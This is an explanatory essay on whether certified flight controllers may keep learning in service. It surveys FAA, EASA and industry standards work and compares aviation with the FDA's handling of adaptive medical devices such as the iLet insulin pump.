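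As of 2026, the established methods mostly cover components that finish learning before they enter service, and even for these the evidence is often thin. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 test pictures, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in 1,000, provided that the pictures are a fair sample of those it will process in service. The developer has to justify that assumption in the safety case, but the sample will not include pictures of things that nobody expected.

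Nancy Leveson, one of the strongest critics, objected in 2011 that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does. Haddon-Cave's findings on the Nimrod support her. Robin Bloomfield and Rushby have since accepted much of this criticism. Their revised method, Assurance 2.0, requires developers to search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record how they answered each one. This should help if the developers want to find defeaters, but that is harder to ensure when they work for the company seeking the certificate.

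Calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves doesn't solve the problem either. In 2017, Graydon and his NASA colleague Michael Holloway examined a dozen published methods for doing this and found they could give implausible results. Leveson also complained that the evidence for safety cases was mostly anecdotal. A fair test would have two groups of developers build similar systems, one writing safety cases and the other following a standard, and count the hazards each group missed. It would be expensive, and because aviation accidents are so rare, even a very large trial might not show which group had built the safer aircraft.

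## May a certified controller go on learning in service?

The FAA has apparently never certified a flight controller that learns in service. Jacklin found none in 2008. Konatala, Müller and colleagues wrote in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024) that there were still none, but they cite earlier publications for this, so it isn't an independent check. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still calls for new standards and certification processes before aircraft use AI in safety-critical systems.

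This record is weak evidence that such controllers are unsafe, because it doesn't show how many developers applied. A regulator that has certified none may have refused ten applications or never received any.

### What the FAA's study recommended

The FAA paid for a study of the problem, which NASA's Langley Research Center began and Honeywell finished. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted to use DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, as far as possible, and to suggest alternatives where the guidance didn't fit. They concluded that it is hard to say how the guidance applies to adaptive systems in general, because they differ too much, but that engineers can work it out for a specific system. The Honeywell team did this for one example controller, going through DO-178C objective by objective and recording how adaptation affected each.

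They also identified extra objectives that the whole system might have to meet before anyone could verify it adequately. They recommend how to derive, validate and verify an adaptive system's requirements, and they want developers to start this work at the level of the whole system, before writing software.

Engineers can test a requirement written at the level of the aircraft's behaviour without knowing what the controller will learn. A hypothetical example is "After any single control surface jams, the error in pitch rate must fall below 1 degree per second within two seconds", which doesn't mention the weights. Such requirements partly answer Rushby's objection that the requirements for an adaptive system are incomplete. But somebody still has to choose which failures to list, and the list will omit damage that nobody thought of.

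The study's findings are not FAA policy. If engineers have to work out the guidance separately for each system, a first approval would help later applicants less than they might hope, because their controllers could differ from the approved one in important ways.

### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" systems, which have finished learning, from "learning" systems, which have not. The FAA can assess a learned system before it enters service. ACAS X, the newest standard for airborne collision avoidance, is one example. Its designers used machine learning to produce weighted risk models, which replaced the scenario-based design of the older TCAS.

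A manufacturer can collect data in service, retrain a learned system and release a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often manufacturers can issue updates, and wants assurance methods that require effort in proportion to the revision.

The FAA says it is impossible to qualify each version of a system that keeps learning in service, so the developer has to assure the safety of the learning itself. This might require new regulations that call for active monitoring of performance or repeated certification, for example. The FAA called methods for these learning systems "a lower priority" and expected them to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years. It thought regulators might agree on methods for the most critical uses of learned systems, which stop learning before they enter service, within three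 to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

The roadmap is a plan and creates no legal requirements. The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned systems, because they require only that equipment performs its intended function and that its failures are sufficiently unlikely or harmless. It considers the software guidance inadequate, since nobody can trace a network's thousands of weights to written requirements.

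One of the roadmap's principles is an incremental approach. The FAA agrees criteria with each applicant in a project-specific issue paper, rather than writing a single standard of evidence for all AI. It records the final criteria as special conditions, and generalises once it has experience from several projects. It wants those projects to start with experimental aircraft and small drones, where failures do less harm. The regulator therefore also learns in steps, which adds a fourth kind of increment to layers, stages and changes.

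The FAA has set dates for this work, but its progress has been hard to follow from outside. It planned to issue a draft policy statement in late 2024, telling applicants to disclose early any use of AI, and papers on its settled positions in early 2026. According to the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, no draft policy on aircraft certification was open for comment on 28 September 2026.

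The FAA and NASA are also studying a way to organise safety arguments around what they call Overarching Properties. The developer argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system produces it, and that anything else in the system is harmless. The FAA expects the last, "innocuity", to be the hardest to show for AI. It would be harder still for a learning controller, because the developer would also have to show that everything the controller might later learn is harmless.

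### The European rules and the industry standard

European regulators are further along in writing rules, though the rules are not yet in force for aircraft. The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI. It reaches aviation by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation, according to a paper EASA (2026) wrote for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. To meet the Act's requirements, EASA published detailed specifications on 10 November 2025 in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it still presents as a proposal. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA was still doing that work in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

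EASA's guidance from March 2024 covered only models that developers freeze before approval. EASA (2026) released a draft third edition in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. Konatala and colleagues had criticised the guidance in 2024 for leaving out more autonomous systems, and the draft starts to fill that gap. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight. The agents that flew the X-62A, for example, did their reinforcement learning in simulation before take-off. EASA's levels of automation describe how much a person is involved, not whether the weights change, so a pilotless aircraft can have a frozen network and a system that only advises the pilot could keep learning.

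The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are jointly writing the industry's guidance on machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. According to their slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, and the learning must end before the system enters service. The committee excluded online learning to limit risk. It also excluded functions that need a development level above C, so the standard would not cover a neural network with full control of an airliner even if its weights were frozen.

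The committee had to address about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as still a draft, due on 31 December 2026, with a study of reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027. Once published, the standard will be voluntary, and a manufacturer can rely on it only as far as the FAA or EASA accepts it.

### Approving future changes in advance

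Medical regulators have an option between approving every version and approving unlimited learning. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, a description of future changes that a manufacturer submits with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA issued final, non-binding guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

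The FDA asks for three things in a plan. The first is a description of each intended change, specific enough to test. Each change must keep the device within its intended use. The second is a protocol covering the data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the software, what tests the new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update and tell users. The third is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes in combination.

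Suppose a company sells software that detects an irregular heartbeat from a wrist sensor, and expects to support a newer sensor next year. Its plan might say it will retrain the software on recordings from the new sensor, then test it on 5,000 recordings from patients whose data it never used in training. The new version must detect at least 95% of the irregular heartbeats and raise no more false alarms than the original. If it fails, the company doesn't release it. The company could not use the plan to add heart attack detection, because that is a different use.

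The law also deals with slow drift. A company can often get a new device cleared by showing it is equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must be with the version the FDA originally cleared. This keeps a series of small changes from gradually lowering the standard for the next device. Comparing a controller with its original baseline similarly catches updates that each look harmless on their own.

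A plan may cover changes that software makes automatically, including changes that differ from one device to another, so in principle it could cover learning in service, but the protocol would be difficult. A company that retrains its software twice a year can run 5,000 test recordings each time, whereas a device that updates itself every few minutes would need automatic tests, which the manufacturer would have to justify beforehand.

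The EU's AI Act contains a similar provision. If a high-risk system continues to learn, changes that its provider specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. But the Act applies to aircraft only through the amended aviation regulation, which adopts the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but not its assessment procedure, so EASA would have to write an equivalent provision for aviation. For a learned system, a plan like the FDA's would fit the FAA's wish for a proportionate way to assure revisions.

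### An insulin pump that adapts to its user

The iLet Bionic Pancreas adapts its insulin doses in service. The FDA cleared it in May 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes, who produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over years and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid, much sooner. Too much can make a person confused or unconscious, and occasionally kills.

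The iLet is an ordinary feedback loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, software calculates a dose every five minutes, and a pump delivers it. The plant is the patient, and patients differ greatly in how much insulin they need. With most automated pumps, a clinician chooses several settings for each patient, such as how much insulin to give for each gram of carbohydrate, and adjusts them at later visits. The iLet starts with only the patient's weight.

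From there the software adapts the steady background dose, the extra doses that correct high glucose, and the doses for meals. The user tells the device only that they are having breakfast and whether it contains the usual amount of carbohydrate, more, or less. If the device repeatedly has to add insulin in the hours after breakfast, it gives more at the start of later breakfasts.

The adaptation cannot change its own learning rule or the glucose target. Users can move the target from 120 milligrams per decilitre to 110 or 130, but neither they nor their doctors can set the doses directly. The device also has a physical limitation that an aircraft controller does not, because it can stop giving insulin but cannot take back a dose, which goes on working for hours. The learning rule therefore has to restrict increases in dose more tightly than decreases.

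The FDA did not have to treat each adapted dose as a new version of the device, because the adaptation was part of what it cleared. A predetermined plan covers changes the manufacturer makes to the software, but this device's software stays the same as it adapts. The evidence is about how its learning rule performs on many people.

The main evidence was a trial that the Bionic Pancreas Research Group published in 2022. The group randomly assigned 219 people to use the device for 13 weeks and 107 to continue their usual treatment with a glucose sensor. The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. It fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% without it. After adjustment, the difference was half a percentage point. People using the device also spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the recommended glucose range,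 with no significant increase in the time their glucose was dangerously low.

The trial was a good test of a learning rule because each participant was a different plant. Each device started from the participant's weight, so the trial contained 219 separate attempts at learning. By contrast, NASA's F-15 engineers tried their networks on one aircraft with a few simulated failures.

The trial says much less about rare harm. Severe low glucose, where the patient needs another person's help, occurred at a rate of 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 without it. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. Nobody in either group had ketoacidosis. The 219 device users were in the trial for about 55 years in total, or 480,000 hours, so by the formula for failure-free running

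ln 20 ÷ 480,000 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

is the lowest rate that the trial could exclude with 95% confidence. That is about 6,000 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure.

The FDA could reasonably accept this because it was comparing the device with the treatment patients already had. People with type 1 diabetes take a dangerous drug every day, and they or their families often choose the dose. A device that controls glucose better, with no clear increase in serious harm, can be worth having even if nobody can show it is extremely safe. Airline passengers, however, already have a very safe alternative in aircraft with conventional controllers.

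The circumstances of a failure also differ:

| | Adaptive insulin pump | Adaptive controller on a damaged airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice bad learning | Usually tens of minutes to hours | Seconds |
| Fallback | Sugar if glucose is low, injections if the pump stops | A controller designed for an intact aircraft |
| People harmed by one failure | Usually one | Possibly everyone aboard |
| How often the learning is needed | Every day, for every user | Perhaps never in an aircraft's life |

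The last row affects the evidence most. If a pump learns badly for some kind of patient, doctors will notice in ordinary use within months, but an airline could fly for decades without finding out whether its adaptive controller copes with a damaged wing.

### The case for freezing and updating

The best argument for freezing a controller is that the system in service is then the one its makers tested. All copies are the same, so evidence from one counts for the others. In a year, a fleet of 500 identical aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours, gives the manufacturer 1.5 million hours of experience with one version. If each controller has learned something different, the manufacturer has 500 versions with 3,000 hours each, and has to argue that they are similar enough to add up their hours.

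Identical copies also make faults easier to diagnose and fix. If one aircraft pitches unexpectedly, engineers can reproduce the event with the same software and correct the fault across the fleet. If the controller kept learning in service, they would first need a record of its weights at the time of the event, and the correction might not suit controllers on other aircraft that had learned differently.

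A manufacturer can still learn from experience after freezing a controller. It can gather data from the whole fleet, remove readings from faulty sensors, retrain the controller, and test the result before anyone flies with it. A controller that learns alone has data only from its own flights, and may learn from a faulty sensor before anyone notices. The FAA is concerned that a learning system could pick up anomalous or inaccurate information and become less safe than the version the agency approved.

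The weakness of this approach is delay. An update that takes six months may be adequate for gradual wear or a new engine type, but it cannot help a crew whose elevator has just jammed.

### The case for learning in service

The original argument for adaptive flight control is that an aircraft may suffer unforeseen damage, and this is still the only argument that no scheme of updates can answer. Konatala and colleagues apply it to loss of control in flight, a leading cause of fatal airline accidents. After a failure, engineers have little confidence in any model of the aircraft prepared beforehand, so their controller learns a new model as it flies. They tested it on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet certified in the European class of large aeroplanes, and say these were the first flights of an automatic control system using online reinforcement learning on an aircraft of that class.

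The method avoids learning the whole aircraft. At each step it estimates only how small changes in the controls affect the motion:

Δx(k+1) = F·Δx(k) + G·Δu(k)

Here Δx is the latest change in the aircraft's motion, Δu is the change in the positions of the control surfaces, and the controller keeps re-estimating F and G from its measurements. It then chooses the Δu that should minimize the sum of future squared errors and adds it to the surfaces' current positions. Suppose moving the elevator by 1 degree used to change the pitch rate by 0.5 degrees per second, and damage cuts this to 0.25. Once the estimate of G reflects the damage, the controller moves the elevator twice as far to get the same effect. As with other learning controllers, this works only if the measurements vary enough.

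The researchers verified 11 of the 15 requirements they set for the controller, including consistent results, low sensitivity to noise, and stable learning over longer manoeuvres. The four they left out were performance in turbulence, the speed and overshoot of the response, handling qualities, and fault tolerance after an engine failure. In place of real faults, they lowered the flaps and landing gear, which also changes how an aircraft responds. This is a sensible and safe first increment, but designers know in advance what flaps do, and gain scheduling already handles them. The flights therefore don't yet show that the controller can do the job that would justify certifying it.

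Differences between users or machines are a less dramatic reason to allow learning in service, but the evidence for it is better. The insulin pump has to suit a small child and a large adult, and the same person's needs change with illness and growth. Engines of the same type also wear differently. The FAA suggests that maintenance software, which compares each component with a computer model of it, could be more thorough if it learned over time. If the software made a mistake, a mechanic might inspect a healthy engine or miss one that needs attention, but the mistake would not move a control surface.

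A controller doesn't always need to learn in order to handle such differences. If someone can measure them beforehand, a table of settings may work as well. Most automated insulin pumps work tolerably with settings that clinicians enter by hand. The 2022 trial let people in the comparison group keep using such pumps if they already had them, but it was not designed to compare those pumps with the iLet. It shows that the iLet improved on the mix of treatments people were using, but not how much of the improvement came from learning.

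### Which conditions favour each?

Learning in service is easiest to justify when the differences a controller must adapt to are large, hard to measure in advance, and present in ordinary use. A monitor should be able to measure the effects of bad learning, which should develop slowly enough for someone to intervene, and the fallback must still work when the learning has failed. Freezing the controller is the better choice when an error could kill many people within seconds, when engineers can list the operating conditions, or when a tested update would arrive in time, and most flying meets at least one of these conditions.

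A badly damaged aircraft meets some of the conditions for learning in service and some of those against it. Its controller most needs to learn then, because no update can arrive and no table covers the damage, but an error could be fatal in seconds and the fallback may not work. Rushby pointed out that if the adaptive mode stays off until the conventional controller can no longer control the aircraft, the argument for certification depends mainly on the switch between them.

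For less extreme cases, the FAA raises a useful question about monitors with a backup controller: if the backup can guarantee safe performance, why not use it all the time? The usual answer is that the more complex controller performs better. A developer who gives this answer for a learning controller should have to measure how much better, as the insulin trial did. On NASA's F-15, the original networks sometimes made the handling worse, so a certifier would have had good reason to prefer the backup.

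Small drones may be the best way to gather the missing evidence. The FAA says level D may be appropriate for software that could make a small drone lose control, which is below the level C ceiling in the draft industry standard. The exclusion of online learning would then be the only obstacle. Drones are also cheap enough to break on purpose. Engineers could damage several hundred of them in different ways, chosen by people outside the project, and count how many recovered with and without learning. Such a test would come much closer to the 219 separate attempts in the insulin trial than any test engineers could run on airliners.
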